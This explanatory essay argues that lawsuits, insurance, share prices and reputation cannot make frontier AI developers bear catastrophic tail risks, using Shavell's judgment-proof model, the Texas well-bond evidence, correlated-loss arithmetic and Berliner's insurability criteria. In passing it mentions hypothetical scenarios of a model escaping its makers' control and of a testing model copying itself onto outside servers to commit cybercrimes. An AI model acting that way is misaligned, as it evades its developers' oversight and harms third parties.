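# Why market reputation and insurance cannot price catastrophic AI tail risks

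## How markets can make a company pay for the risks it creates

A company that puts other people at risk can be made to pay for it. The people it harms can sue, its insurer can charge it more, investors can pay less for its shares, and customers can leave. Economists see each of these as a way of pricing a risk, which means making whoever creates the risk bear a cost equal to the expected harm. The company then has to consider that cost in its decisions, as it does wages and electricity.

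Some legal scholars doubt that markets can price the worst harms that advanced artificial intelligence might do. Their concern is with frontier developers, the few firms (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The harms are tail risks, which are very unlikely outcomes whose harm is so large that it makes up much of the total expected harm. For example, a model might help terrorists build a biological weapon, or it might escape its makers' control. These scholars reason that a firm can lose only what it owns, that insurers can pay only from the capital they hold or can raise, and that after human extinction nobody would be left to claim or to pay.

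### Externalities and the efficient amount of safety

An externality is a cost that falls on people who are not party to the decision or transaction that causes it. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) treats externalities as the core problem of frontier AI because training and releasing these systems creates risks, some of them catastrophic, that the developers do not bear. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) writes that developers and their customers capture most of the benefit of more capable models, while most of the risk falls on third parties who had no choice.

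The textbook remedy is to make the company bear the cost. A tax can do this for carbon dioxide because economists can roughly estimate the harm from a ton of it, whereas tracing a particular flood to a particular chimney is nearly impossible. Weil prefers lawsuits to a tax for AI companies because he thinks the reverse is true of AI. Nobody can say very precisely how much risk a given decision inside an AI company adds, but once a harm has happened, investigators have a fair chance of tracing it to a system and the people who built it.

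The efficient level of care is the point at which another dollar spent on safety prevents only a dollar of expected harm, so a company that bore the full cost of a risk would still leave some of it in place. If a company spends *x* a year on safety, *p(x)* is the yearly chance of disaster at that spending and *H* is the harm, efficient care is the *x* that minimizes the total cost to society, *x + p(x)H*. Cristian Trout, who works for a start-up that insures AI risks, takes this idea from the economist Steven Shavell in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025). In theory, he writes, companies will reach efficient care if everyone is rational and fully informed, the courts work, and there is no other market failure. He also separates care from activity. A driver can reduce the danger to pedestrians by driving more carefully or by driving fewer miles, and a price that reflected the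 full risk would encourage both.

Suppose a developer's models have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe that would kill a million people. If each life is valued at $10 million, the catastrophe would do $10 trillion of harm, so the expected harm is $10 billion a year. A safety measure that costs $2 billion a year and halves the chance would prevent $5 billion of expected harm a year, so it is worth buying. A second measure at the same price that halved the chance again would prevent $2.5 billion a year and still be worth buying. A third would prevent only $1.25 billion and would not be, even though the remaining risk amounts to an average of 250 deaths a year.

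Society as a whole would gain from this spending, but the developer would pay the $2 billion and the $5 billion benefit would go to other people. For the company to have a financial reason to spend the money, something has to turn that benefit into a saving for it.

### Four channels

The first candidate is tort law, under which injured people can sue whoever injured them for compensation. It has two main rules. Under negligence, a company owes damages only if its care fell below a legal standard. Under strict liability, it owes damages however careful it was. Weil's 2024 essay *Your AI Breaks It?* gives dynamite and pet tigers as the classic cases of strict liability. If a pet tiger bites off someone's hand, its owner must pay, however good the fence was. In theory, either rule can lead companies to take efficient care. Strict liability does this by making the company pay for all the harm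 it causes. In the invented case, the developer would expect to pay $10 billion a year in damages without the safety measure and $5 billion with it, so it would be willing to spend $2 billion on the measure. Under negligence, when courts treat the measure as part of reasonable care, a developer owes full damages if it skips the measure and nothing if it adopts it.

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) write in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that negligence is the default rule for AI developers in the United States. They think it conceivable that courts will come to class frontier AI with explosives as an abnormally dangerous activity, but note that judges rarely add to that list. Weil points out that after a car accident the court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk. By analogy, a developer that ran all the usual tests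 would probably escape liability, even if releasing the model was not worth the risk. Ketan Ramakrishnan (2026) replies in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that a court can find the decision to release negligent in itself. Whether courts apply negligence or the rule for abnormally dangerous activities, damages require a living claimant who can tie the injury to the company, a court that still functions, and a defendant with enough money to pay. The link to the company can be hard to show. Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that if a thief uses an AI system to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved.

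Insurance makes a company pay for a risk before any harm occurs. The company pays a premium, usually each year, and the insurer promises to cover a loss. The premium equals the expected loss, which is probability times size, plus a margin for expenses, profit and the capital the insurer must hold in reserve. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, describes premiums as bringing expected losses forward and spreading them over time. An insurer able to cover the whole $10 trillion would have to charge more than $10 billion a year, but could charge a developer about $5 billion less for adopting the safety measure. Insurers also inspect their clients and attach conditions to cover, partly to counter moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. Some of this has worked rather well. Trout recalls that fire insurers in eighteenth-century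 Philadelphia encouraged builders to use brick.

An insurer needs a good deal of information to do this. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that it cannot rationally offer cover if it can assess neither the likelihood nor the size of a loss. It must also be able to tell a careful client from a careless one. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes how insurers against computer attacks relied on long questionnaires that missed the technical detail. They therefore set most premiums by a client's revenue or industry, and companies that improved their security often saw no reduction. The insurer must also be willing to offer cover. US state commissioners had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damages from corporate policies, according to a news report discussed in CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s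 Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). An exclusion is a clause stating that the policy does not pay for a named kind of loss.

Investors price risk when they value a company's shares and set the terms on which they lend to it. If they expect the developer to lose $10 billion a year to damages or premiums, then at a discount rate of 10 percent the company is worth $100 billion less. Buying the safety measure would restore $30 billion of that, even after its cost. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes a more deliberate version, in which an independent index would rate developers' safety practices much as agencies rate debt, and safer developers would pay less for capital. Both versions work only if investors can tell which companies are safer and expect the company to bear the loss. Shareholders who care only about returns have no reason to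 mark down a share for harm that other people will bear, so share prices mostly reflect costs that courts, insurers and customers have already imposed.

A company with a bad reputation can lose customers, partners and staff without any court being involved. This threat deters harm best when the victims are the company's own customers. A chatbot that invents facts annoys the people who pay for it, and a firm that fixes the fault wins their business, so safety here is part of product quality. Trout contrasts this with third-party harm, which falls on people who are neither customers nor business partners of the firm. One of his examples is a model, still in testing and without customers, that copies itself onto outside servers and commits several major cybercrimes. Buyers may still avoid such a company. Ramakrishnan cites studies in which the risk of reputational harm from litigation deterred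 companies more than the money they stood to lose. But the threat depends on someone finding out what the company did or failed to do, and having something to withhold from it, such as business or labor.

These channels depend on one another. Liability insurance covers only what the law makes a company owe, and liability insurers make 90 percent of all payments to tort victims, by one estimate that Trout quotes. Where the law imposes no liability, a company has none to insure, and its investors have one less cost to worry about.

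### Two kinds of catastrophe

In a mass-casualty catastrophe, very many people die, but courts, insurers and governments keep working. The invented case, with its million deaths, is an example. Weil uses the same figure and describes a financial problem. Claimants and courts would still exist, but the award would bankrupt the company and exceed any plausible insurance policy.

After an extinction-level catastrophe, no person or institution is left to sue, claim, pay or trade. Weil also mentions disasters that people survive but the legal system does not. For pricing, these are close to extinction, since a right to damages is worth nothing without a court to enforce it. He calls all of these risks uninsurable, but the difference matters for remedies because finding a richer payer helps after a million deaths but not after extinction.

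### The argument, step by step

Set out in order, the case against relying on markets for these risks runs like this:

1. A profit-seeking company that no rule compels will spend on safety only as long as another dollar spent saves the company at least a dollar.
2. Damages can take from a company no more than it owns, because limited liability means that shareholders can lose what they invested but do not owe the company's remaining debts. The worst harms from AI would exceed what any developer owns.
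3. Insurers can add to that sum only up to their capacity, the largest loss they are able and willing to cover, and can charge sensibly only for losses whose probability they can estimate. The worst harms from AI fail on both counts.
4. Share prices and lending terms reflect only the losses that investors expect to bear themselves, and those stop at the value of what they put in.
5. Customers and partners punish what they can observe, and a very rare disaster gives them little to observe until it happens. Even then they can withhold no more than the company's future business.
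6. After extinction there are no claimants, insurers, investors or customers, so a company cannot face any bill at all.
7. Therefore, for the worst harms from AI, the four channels together charge a developer less than the harm it should expect to cause, and it will take less than efficient care unless something else makes it take more.

For mass-casualty catastrophes, the argument depends on the claims about assets, insurers, investors and customers, which are all partly empirical, while for extinction it depends almost entirely on the sixth step.

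The weak form of the conclusion is that markets discipline developers somewhat, but too little. The developer in the invented case might turn down a $2 billion measure that is worth $5 billion to everyone else. The strong form is that markets provide no discipline at all, so the developer would have no financial reason to spend anything on guarding against the catastrophe.

Van der Merwe and colleagues hold the weak form. They write that tort law cannot give a company the financial incentive to take proper care against harms whose damages would exceed its capitalization, so it can complement safety rules set in advance but not replace them. Ramakrishnan later reaches much the same view in a fuller treatment. Schwarcz and Wolff make the case about insurers in particular, and prefer laws that require companies to report risks and incidents.

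In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil comes closer to the strong form. He argues that once a possible harm is big enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no further financial reason to care whether it gets bigger. This matters a great deal, he thinks, because most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for compensation to be feasible. But he reaches the opposite conclusion to Ramakrishnan, and wants courts to charge companies for the risk itself when a smaller accident reveals it.

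None of these writers defends the strong form for every catastrophe, and they write much more about damages and insurance than about share prices. Trout accepts part of the argument, calling literally existential risks "obviously" uninsurable on commercial terms. But he doubts that limited assets are what mainly distorts the largest developers' decisions, and he worries more about the race for market share. He also expects that insurers, with some help from policymakers, could make developers more careful about catastrophes short of extinction. Where the risk of these catastrophes is correlated with the risk of extinction, he expects that work to reduce the first would also reduce the second.

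## Why a company ignores harm beyond what it can lose

A person or company is judgment-proof if it could not pay the full damages that a court might award. Some writers keep the term for defendants with no assets, but *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) applies it to anyone who might do more harm than they could pay for, including some very rich companies. One of Shavell's examples is an electric utility with assets of $100 million that is considering building a nuclear plant. A bad accident could cause billions of dollars of losses, but the utility would lose $100 million whether the losses came to one billion or ten. Shavell asked how much such a company would spend on safety, and whether it would build the plant when it should not.

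### Care when the harm exceeds the assets

Efficient care is the safety spending *x* that minimizes *x + p(x)H*. Under strict liability, a company with assets of *w* pays *H* after a disaster if it can, and *w* if it cannot, so it minimizes *x + p(x)·min(w, H)* instead. If *w* is at least *H*, the two sums are the same and the company takes efficient care. If *w* is smaller, the company chooses its safety spending as if the harm were only *w*.

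Each extra dollar of care lowers the chance of disaster by a small amount, *–p′(x)*. Care is efficient where *–p′(x)H = 1*, but the company stops at *–p′(x)w = 1*. Because *w* is smaller than *H*, the company spends a dollar only if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than efficiency requires. Shavell assumes that the early dollars lower the chance most, so the company stops too soon. He proves that an injurer with very little to lose takes no care, and that care then rises with assets. An injurer that cares only about average returns reaches the efficient level when it could pay for the harm in full.

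In the invented case, a developer worth $100 billion has an expected loss of $100 million a year without the safety measure, so halving the chance of catastrophe saves it $50 million. A developer worth $1.75 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value after its first day of public trading (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, November 2026), would save $875 million. Both companies would turn the measure down because it costs $2 billion, even though it prevents $5 billion of expected harm. A company would need $4 trillion at stake to break even.

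Both companies have some financial reason to reduce the risk. The larger one would pay up to $875 million a year to halve it, and would buy plenty of cheaper precautions. But it would not pay to make a catastrophe smaller if the smaller one would still bankrupt it. Suppose a containment system left the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 but cut the deaths from a million to 200,000. The system would prevent $8 billion of expected harm a year. But a catastrophe would still do $2 trillion of harm, which is more than everything the company has, so the company would gain nothing financially from the system. Weil's claim that the size of a bankrupting harm makes no difference to the company is right for precautions of this kind.

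Limited assets also distort the decision to run a dangerous system at all, as they did for the utility and its nuclear plant. A developer that bought both worthwhile measures would spend $4 billion a year and still leave $2.5 billion of expected harm, so the system ought to run only if its benefits exceed $6.5 billion a year. The $100 billion developer would skip the measures and run the system for any profit above $100 million.

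Full insurance would make the company face the whole cost of the harm through its premium, but Shavell explains why it has little reason to buy such cover. Someone with $30,000 who insures against a liability of $100,000 spends 70 percent of the premium on losses that would otherwise have fallen on the victims. For the $100 billion developer, that share would be 99 percent. A person who dislikes risk might still buy the policy if their assets were not too far below the harm, but in Shavell's model a company that cares only about average returns never does.

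### How negligence changes the result

Negligence gives companies a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does, because a careful company owes nothing under negligence. Shavell shows that this incentive leads some companies to take efficient care even though they could not pay for the harm in full.

If the $2 billion measure is the legal standard, a developer that adopts it avoids its entire expected loss instead of half, so the developer needs only $2 trillion at stake for the measure to pay for itself.

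| What the company can lose | Expected yearly loss without the measure | Yearly saving under strict liability | Yearly saving under negligence | Buys the $2 billion measure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $100 million | $50 million | $100 million | Under neither rule |
| $1.75 trillion | $1.75 billion | $875 million | $1.75 billion | Under neither rule |
| $3 trillion | $3 billion | $1.5 billion | $3 billion | Only under negligence |
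| $10 trillion | $10 billion | $5 billion | $10 billion | Under both |

This advantage comes with a drawback, because a company that has met the legal standard ignores the $5 billion of expected harm that remains each year. It may therefore run a system that does more harm than good, however much money it has. The advantage also depends on damages being the company's main fear. If a million deaths would ruin a developer anyway, because governments would ban its products or customers would abandon it, proving in court that it had been careful would not save it. The measure would again be worth only half the expected loss, and the threshold would go back to $4 trillion.

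Shavell treated care as an effort that leaves the injurer's assets untouched, like driving slowly. But most corporate safety costs money, and a company that spends money on safety has less left to compensate its victims. *Bankruptcy and Care Choice* (Beard, 1990) showed that, as a result, a company close to bankruptcy may take too much care as well as too little, and that richer companies do not necessarily take more. If a company with assets *w* spends *x* on care, and *p(x)* is the remaining chance of a disaster, its owners' expected cost is *x + p(x)(w – x)*. An extra dollar of care costs them only about *1 – p(x)* dollars, because they would have lost that dollar anyway in a disaster. If the chance of disaster is still one half after the precaution, they bear about 50 cents of each extra dollar, and their victims bear the rest through lower compensation.

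The discount is very small for rare disasters. With the measure in place, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 2,000, so the discount on $2 billion of spending is $1 million. Shavell (2005) accepts Beard's point in a note to *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that Trout quotes, and both Shavell and Trout consider the point less important when the harm is less likely. Trout adds that the discount applies only to care that makes an accident less likely, not less severe. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* argues that when care costs money, strict liability produces more of it than negligence does, which is the opposite of Shavell's ranking. In the invented case, a $1 million discount is too small to reverse Shavell's ranking, because negligence adds $875 million to the measure's value for the $1.75 trillion developer.

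### Insolvency, limited liability and rescue

The single letter *w* hides three different limits on what a company and its owners can lose.

Insolvency is the most basic limit on what a company can lose. A debtor cannot pay more than it has, whether or not it is a company. Even a sole trader, who is personally liable for all the business's debts, can go bankrupt with most of them unpaid.

Limited liability adds a second barrier, which stops the company's creditors from claiming the shareholders' houses and savings. If Elon Musk's company xAI caused a disaster, victims could not claim Musk's own money unless a court "pierced the corporate veil", which means holding a shareholder liable for the company's debts. Trout is therefore too generous when he gives Musk's fortune, which he put at $374 billion in mid-2025, as one reason why xAI looked better able to pay than other start-ups. Musk could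 choose to put more money in, but an investor has little reason to rescue a company that owes more than it will ever be worth.

A shareholder can also be another company. If a technology giant put its most dangerous work into a subsidiary, and courts respected the separation, victims could collect only what the subsidiary owned. The parent's hundreds of billions would be protected, just as Musk's savings would be. Abolishing limited liability would prevent this and raise *w*, perhaps by a lot for a company whose owners are rich. Some limit would remain, because shareholders can become insolvent too.

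The third limit comes from the government. Trout uses the economists' term "charity hazard" for the carelessness that comes from expecting public help. Governments cannot credibly promise to let a vital industry collapse or to leave disaster victims without relief. He thinks the frontier AI disasters that experts warn of would be large enough to force an emergency response. US administrations of both parties have also increasingly come to see the industry as critical to the economy and national security.

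In the model, expecting a rescue lowers *w*. If the owners of the $1.75 trillion developer think there is an even chance that the government would step in and preserve their stake, the measure saves them about $440 million a year instead of $875 million. With the same expectation, even a $4 trillion company would no longer break even. But a rescue that keeps the data centers running and wipes out the shareholders doesn't change their incentive, nor does relief for victims if the government later makes the company repay the cost. Trout briefly examined the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill and found that the public's charity was quite limited, although the companies relied on the government's emergency services. He also notes that a disaster might bring a regulatory backlash instead of a bailout. Expected rescue is therefore the least certain of the three limits, and the argument does not depend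 on it.

### Evidence from hazardous industries

If companies respond to these limits, some should try to lower *w* on purpose. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for signs of this in industries whose workers fall ill many years after exposure to carcinogens or other hazards. The eventual damages are very large, and the delay gives a company time to move the dangerous work into a small separate firm with little to lose. They linked the growing threat of liability for these illnesses during the 1970s to substantial shifts in the rate at which small corporations entered risky sectors, and suggested that companies were spinning off hazardous work to protect their assets.

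This evidence is only suggestive, because small firms may have multiplied in dangerous industries for reasons unrelated to lawsuits. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* compared toxic releases across US states and over time, as laws making polluters pay for hazardous waste cleanup varied. It found that strict liability made releases rarer and less severe, after accounting for the possibility that pollution affects which states adopt the rule. The effect varied with firm size. Small firms may have moved into riskier processes, as the theory predicts, but their number had not necessarily grown.

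The best evidence comes from a 2001 Texas law, studied in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019), that made every oil and gas producer in the state post a bond. Before the law, a small driller could pump a well dry, go bankrupt and leave the state with an "orphan", an unplugged well that can pollute groundwater. Plugging one typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. Most small producers bought their bonds from an insurer, which promised to pay the state, up to the value of the bond, if the producer went out of business and left environmental damage behind. Producers with poor records or weak finances had to pay more.

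Texas introduced the rule in a way that made it unusually easy to study. Boomhower (2015), in *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets*, explains that each producer had to comply when it next renewed its yearly license, and the renewal month depended on when the firm had first applied, often many years earlier. For a year, then, some producers had bonds and others did not, for reasons unrelated to their safety. Boomhower could therefore compare the output of the two groups in the same month.

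Many small producers left. The online appendix to *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* reports that the exit rate rose by 5 to 7 percentage points, from a base of about 10 percent. Among the smallest fifth of producers, about 17 percent left in the year before the rule took effect and 28 percent left in the year it did. The rate among the largest fifth stayed at about 7 percent. The smallest 80 percent of firms cut output by about 5 percent on average, while the largest fifth, which produced most of the oil and gas, did not measurably change theirs.

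The environmental record also improved. Departing firms left 65 percent fewer orphan wells per lease they had operated. Violations of water protection rules fell by about 23 percent, and blowouts (uncontrolled well eruptions) fell by 69 percent per active drilling rig. These figures compare Texas before and after the law, so they are less secure than the results for output. When Boomhower used neighboring Louisiana as a comparison, the estimated fall in blowouts shrank to 51 percent.

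The pattern across firms fits Shavell's model well. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), violations by small drillers fell noticeably while those by large drillers hardly changed, as expected if the large ones already had enough to lose. Part of the improvement came from the worst firms leaving and more careful firms taking over their production, so the figures do not measure how much safer any single driller became. The bonds also did not solve the problem permanently, since Texas had a record backlog of more than 11,000 orphan wells in 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (2026).

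The model looks at how a firm's assets compare with the harm it might do, so a Texan with a few old wells can be compared with a company like OpenAI. A $100 billion developer could pay for 1 percent of the hypothetical catastrophe, while many of those drillers could cover a larger share of the harm from their wells. A more important difference than size is that abandoned wells are common and cheap enough for an insurer to price.

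### Could the developers pay?

Trout used to regard limited assets as the main distortion in the AI industry, and says he was surprised to change his mind. In his 2025 paper, he asked whether each developer could pay a sudden liability of $20 billion. He chose that figure because he wanted to know how much insurance could help, and he thinks it is about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. He did not intend it as an estimate of what an AI catastrophe would cost.

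Based on mid-2025 figures, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily have covered a $20 billion loss, since each had assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars and a market value in the trillions. Smaller firms such as Mistral, worth about $6 billion, would probably have gone bankrupt. The outcome was less certain for Anthropic, then worth about $60 billion, and OpenAI, worth $300 billion. Both were losing money, and OpenAI probably did not have $20 billion in cash. They might have raised the money from investors, or the investors might have pulled out. Trout concluded that limited assets could distort the decisions of many start-ups, but that $20 billion "just isn't so large a number" for most of the key players.

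Events since then have strengthened his case, because Anthropic is now worth enough to have good reason to worry about a $20 billion lawsuit. The $1.75 trillion value that the Associated Press reported is about 29 times the one Trout used, and the shares sold in the offering were worth about $81 billion, four times the liability he tested. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (December 2026) reported that Anthropic's share price was 45 percent above the offer price by December 4, 2026, which implies a value of about $2.2 trillion.

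But at $10 million a life, 2,000 deaths amount to $20 billion in harm. The hypothetical catastrophe is 500 times larger, and no developer passes the test at that size. Trout's result and Shavell's can both be true because they concern disasters of different sizes. Lawsuits can give a rich developer good reason to prevent a very bad accident but too little reason to prevent one that kills a million people.

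Even $2.2 trillion overstates what the victims would get. Market value reflects profits that investors expect over many years. A catastrophe would wipe out many of those profits, and a worse one would wipe out more. Anyone trying to sell the company to pay its victims would find few buyers for a model that had just killed a million people. The company would still have cash, chips and perhaps some data centers, but secured lenders would be entitled to be paid first from the assets they had lent against. Trout observes that most of what AI start-ups own is intangible, such as algorithms and know-how, and loses much of its value in a bankruptcy. The staff could leave too, since California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor.

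Deterrence, though, depends on what the owners would lose, and that includes future profits even if the victims could not collect them. This is why the invented case uses market value for *w*. Trout makes a similar point with a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, in which a company fears bankruptcy partly because it would lose its future earnings. If lawsuits are the main threat to its survival, it may take even more care than is efficient. Market value is therefore a fair, even generous, measure of the incentive to take care, though a poor measure of the compensation available. Even with *w* set at market value, the $1.75 trillion developer turns the safety measure down.

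Trout's deeper objection is that the money a company stands to lose may not drive these decisions. He doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Musk would act much differently if the law made their companies keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. They are racing for a market that they expect to be enormous, and research into rare catastrophes gives a company no reliable lead over its rivals. A start-up that is burning through its investors' money is most likely to fail by falling behind. In Evans and Gilpatric's model, a company in that position takes even less care than one would predict from its limited assets alone. Trout also expects overconfidence to play a part, since the company most willing to build a powerful system quickly is probably the one that most underestimates the danger.

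The invented case partly supports him. Suppose a developer could pay the full $10 trillion but believed that the yearly chance of catastrophe was 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000. It would value the measure at $500 million and refuse to pay $2 billion for it. Giving companies more to lose would not help much if they misjudged the odds that badly. But a developer with no rivals and a perfect estimate of the risk would also refuse the measure if it had only $1.75 trillion to lose. Either problem alone is enough to stop a developer from buying the measure, and a frontier developer may well have both.

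## Why insurers cannot carry huge linked losses

An insurer can supply some of the money that a developer lacks. But insurers promise to pay out far more than they own. They can do this safely because their clients' losses rarely happen at the same time, whereas in an AI catastrophe the losses would come all at once.

### How pooling works and when it fails

Suppose 10,000 companies each face a 1 percent chance of losing $1 million this year. An insurer that covers all of them can expect about 100 claims, or $100 million. If the losses are unrelated, the total will almost certainly be close to that, so the insurer can cover each company for a premium a little above $10,000.

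A short calculation shows what the insurer relies on. Let *σ²* be the variance of the loss on one policy, which measures how far the loss tends to stray from its average. Let *n* be the number of policies and *ρ* the correlation between any two losses, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always come together. The variance of the total is the sum of *n* variances, each *σ²*, and *n(n – 1)* covariances, each *ρσ²*. Dividing by *n²* gives the variance of the average loss per policy:

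*σ²/n + (1 – 1/n)ρσ²*

As the insurer sells more policies, the first term shrinks toward zero and the second approaches *ρσ²*. A big enough pool removes nearly all the uncertainty in the average loss if *ρ* is 0, but if *ρ* is 1, the average over 10,000 policies is just as uncertain as the loss on one. Insurers call losses correlated when they tend to strike many policyholders at once.

Even a weak correlation undoes most of the benefit of pooling. In the example, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of a single company's loss is about $99,500. The standard deviation of the average loss across 10,000 companies is about $1,000 if the losses are unrelated, but about $10,000 if their correlation is only 0.01. Expanding the pool to a million policies lowers the second figure only to $9,950. A correlation this weak is also hard to notice. It would arise if, on top of the unrelated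 losses, there were a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a shared fault that triggered every policy, and the insurer's records would probably look normal for thousands of years before that happened.

Correlation also changes how much money the insurer must hold. European regulators expect insurers to be able to survive all but the worst year in 200. If the 10,000 losses are unrelated, about $126 million is enough, because more than 126 claims will come in fewer than one year in 200. If the losses are perfectly linked, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other, so it needs the whole $10 billion.

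Each company has the same 1 percent chance of a loss in both cases, and the total expected loss is $100 million, but the premiums are very different. Suppose the insurer raises the money from investors who want a return of 8 percent a year for putting it at risk. For unrelated losses, that return adds about $10 million to the yearly bill, and each company pays about $11,000. For perfectly linked losses, it adds $800 million, and each company pays $90,000, nine times its expected loss.

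Insurers cover linked losses of moderate size. A hurricane can wreck thousands of houses in Florida at once, and the insurers pass part of the cost to reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers. A reinsurer can use the same capital to back Florida storms and Japanese earthquakes because the two are unlikely to strike in the same year. This works as long as the reinsurer's pool contains many unrelated risks and each is small compared with the capital behind it.

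The hypothetical AI catastrophe is large compared with anyone's capital. An insurer that held $10 trillion against it would owe investors $800 billion a year, on top of the expected loss of $10 billion. The premium would be $810 billion, or 81 times the expected loss. If five developers each carried the same risk independently, one fund of $10 trillion could back them all, since two catastrophes in one year would be extremely unlikely. Each developer would still pay about $170 billion a year. With 80 independent developers, each one's share of the capital cost would fall to $10 billion, equal to its expected loss.

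A 1-in-200 rule would not force an insurer to hold this money, because a 1-in-1,000 disaster is too rare for the rule to cover. An insurer could collect $10 billion a year, report excellent profits, and collapse when the claim came. Like its client, it would then be judgment-proof, and the victims would get little more than they would have without the insurer.

### Berliner's nine criteria

In 1982 the Swiss Re actuary Baruch Berliner set out nine criteria for deciding whether private insurers can cover a risk. Insurers still use them. The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, applied them to generative AI in October 2025, drawing on a survey of 600 people who buy insurance for companies. According to CSIS, generative AI failed three of the criteria, passed one and had significant trouble with the other five. CSIS lists the three failed criteria twice, and both lists include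 maximum possible loss and information asymmetry, but the third is loss frequency in one list and average loss in the other.

That assessment covered everyday errors as well as disasters. The invented catastrophe does worse:

| Criterion | What the insurer needs | The invented catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses that happen by chance | Partly meets it: a model might escape control by accident, but a terrorist who uses one acts on purpose |
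| Maximum possible loss | A worst case that its capital can absorb | Fails, at $10 trillion |
| Average loss | Claims of a fairly stable size | Fails, because no such claim has ever occurred |
| Loss frequency | Enough losses to reveal how often they happen | Fails, at one in 1,000 years |
| Information asymmetry | Knowledge of the risk close to the client's own | Fails for now, because developers know far more about their models |
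| Premium | A price that covers its costs and that the client will pay | Fails, at $810 billion a year |
| Cover limits | A limit high enough to be worth buying | Fails, because the highest available limits are a tiny share of the harm |
| Public policy | Cover that does not encourage harm | Meets it if the insurer can control moral hazard |
| Law | Permission to sell the cover | Mostly meets it, though insurers cannot generally cover a client's deliberate wrongdoing |

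The average loss is hard to estimate even for ordinary AI claims. CSIS lists losses from false or fabricated AI output and from copyright claims, ranging from 812 Canadian dollars for a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot to $1.5 billion for Anthropic's copyright settlement. Insurers can use decades of warehouse fires to estimate what a typical one costs, but AI claims differ in size by a factor of a million or more.

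Information asymmetry creates two problems, moral hazard and adverse selection. Adverse selection means that the riskiest companies are the most eager to buy insurance. If an insurer cannot tell them apart from careful companies, it has to charge everyone premiums high enough to cover the riskier ones, and the careful ones drop out. There are only a few frontier developers to insure, so losing even one or two careful ones would leave a much riskier pool.

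Berliner's list has no separate entry for correlation. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) condenses his criteria to six and makes independence of losses one of them. This change is useful because a risk made up of small claims can pass every test of size and still ruin an insurer if the claims arrive at the same time.

### Why one model links so many losses

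Ten thousand loan officers make different mistakes. If their banks replace them with the same AI model, a single flaw can produce the same mistake at every bank on the same day. The banks may be in different countries and have nothing else in common, so an insurer that covered them all would think its portfolio was well spread.

Three providers account for more than 80 percent of AI model deployments, according to Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. Lenders, hospitals, law firms and recruiters may therefore all depend on the same few systems. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that insurers could absorb a very large loss at one company, but not a mistake by an AI provider that causes 1,000 or 10,000 losses. Linked losses can also occur within a single company. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, gives the example of a badly calibrated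 vision system on a production line, which could pass a whole run of defective goods before anyone noticed, leading to thousands of identical claims instead of one.

Customers' losses are not perfectly correlated, because customers use models for different jobs and add their own safeguards. A flaw that ruins a bank's lending decisions might not affect a hospital. Even so, a correlation *ρ* of only 0.01 was enough to multiply the uncertainty by ten in the pool of 10,000 policies.

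The losses in the invented catastrophe are linked in a different way, because one event would cause a million deaths and lead to a million claims against one developer. Having clients in many industries would not help that developer's insurer. The same event would also produce claims on life, health and business policies, many of them sold by other insurers, which would have to sell investments to pay, probably while markets were falling. Trout and colleagues warn that, in the worst case, even a catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could erase several trillion dollars of economic output if it set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover. This is why the insurance industry's total wealth overstates what it could pay after such a disaster.

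### Estimating a loss that has never happened

Insurers usually learn how to price a new risk by selling cover with low limits and many exclusions, then expanding it after they have seen the claims. Cyber insurance grew this way over about 20 years. Trout points out that waiting for claims is not feasible with a new catastrophic risk, because the first useful data point could be the loss that bankrupts the insurer. He finds that insurers typically leave the market instead.

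Insurers learn little about the risk of a catastrophe from years without one. The chance of getting through a century without a catastrophe is 90 percent if the yearly risk is 1 in 1,000, and still 37 percent if it is 1 in 100. A quiet century is therefore only weak evidence for the lower figure, although the expected harm is ten times as large under the higher one. An insurer would need about 3,000 years without a catastrophe to show with 95 percent confidence that the yearly risk was below 1 in 1,000.

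An insurer would also need the risk to stay the same while it gathered claims. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months, or grows about eightfold in a year. Claims from last year's models may therefore be a poor guide to the risk from this year's. Trout and colleagues add that an insurer's large private collection of claims would soon lose much of its value.

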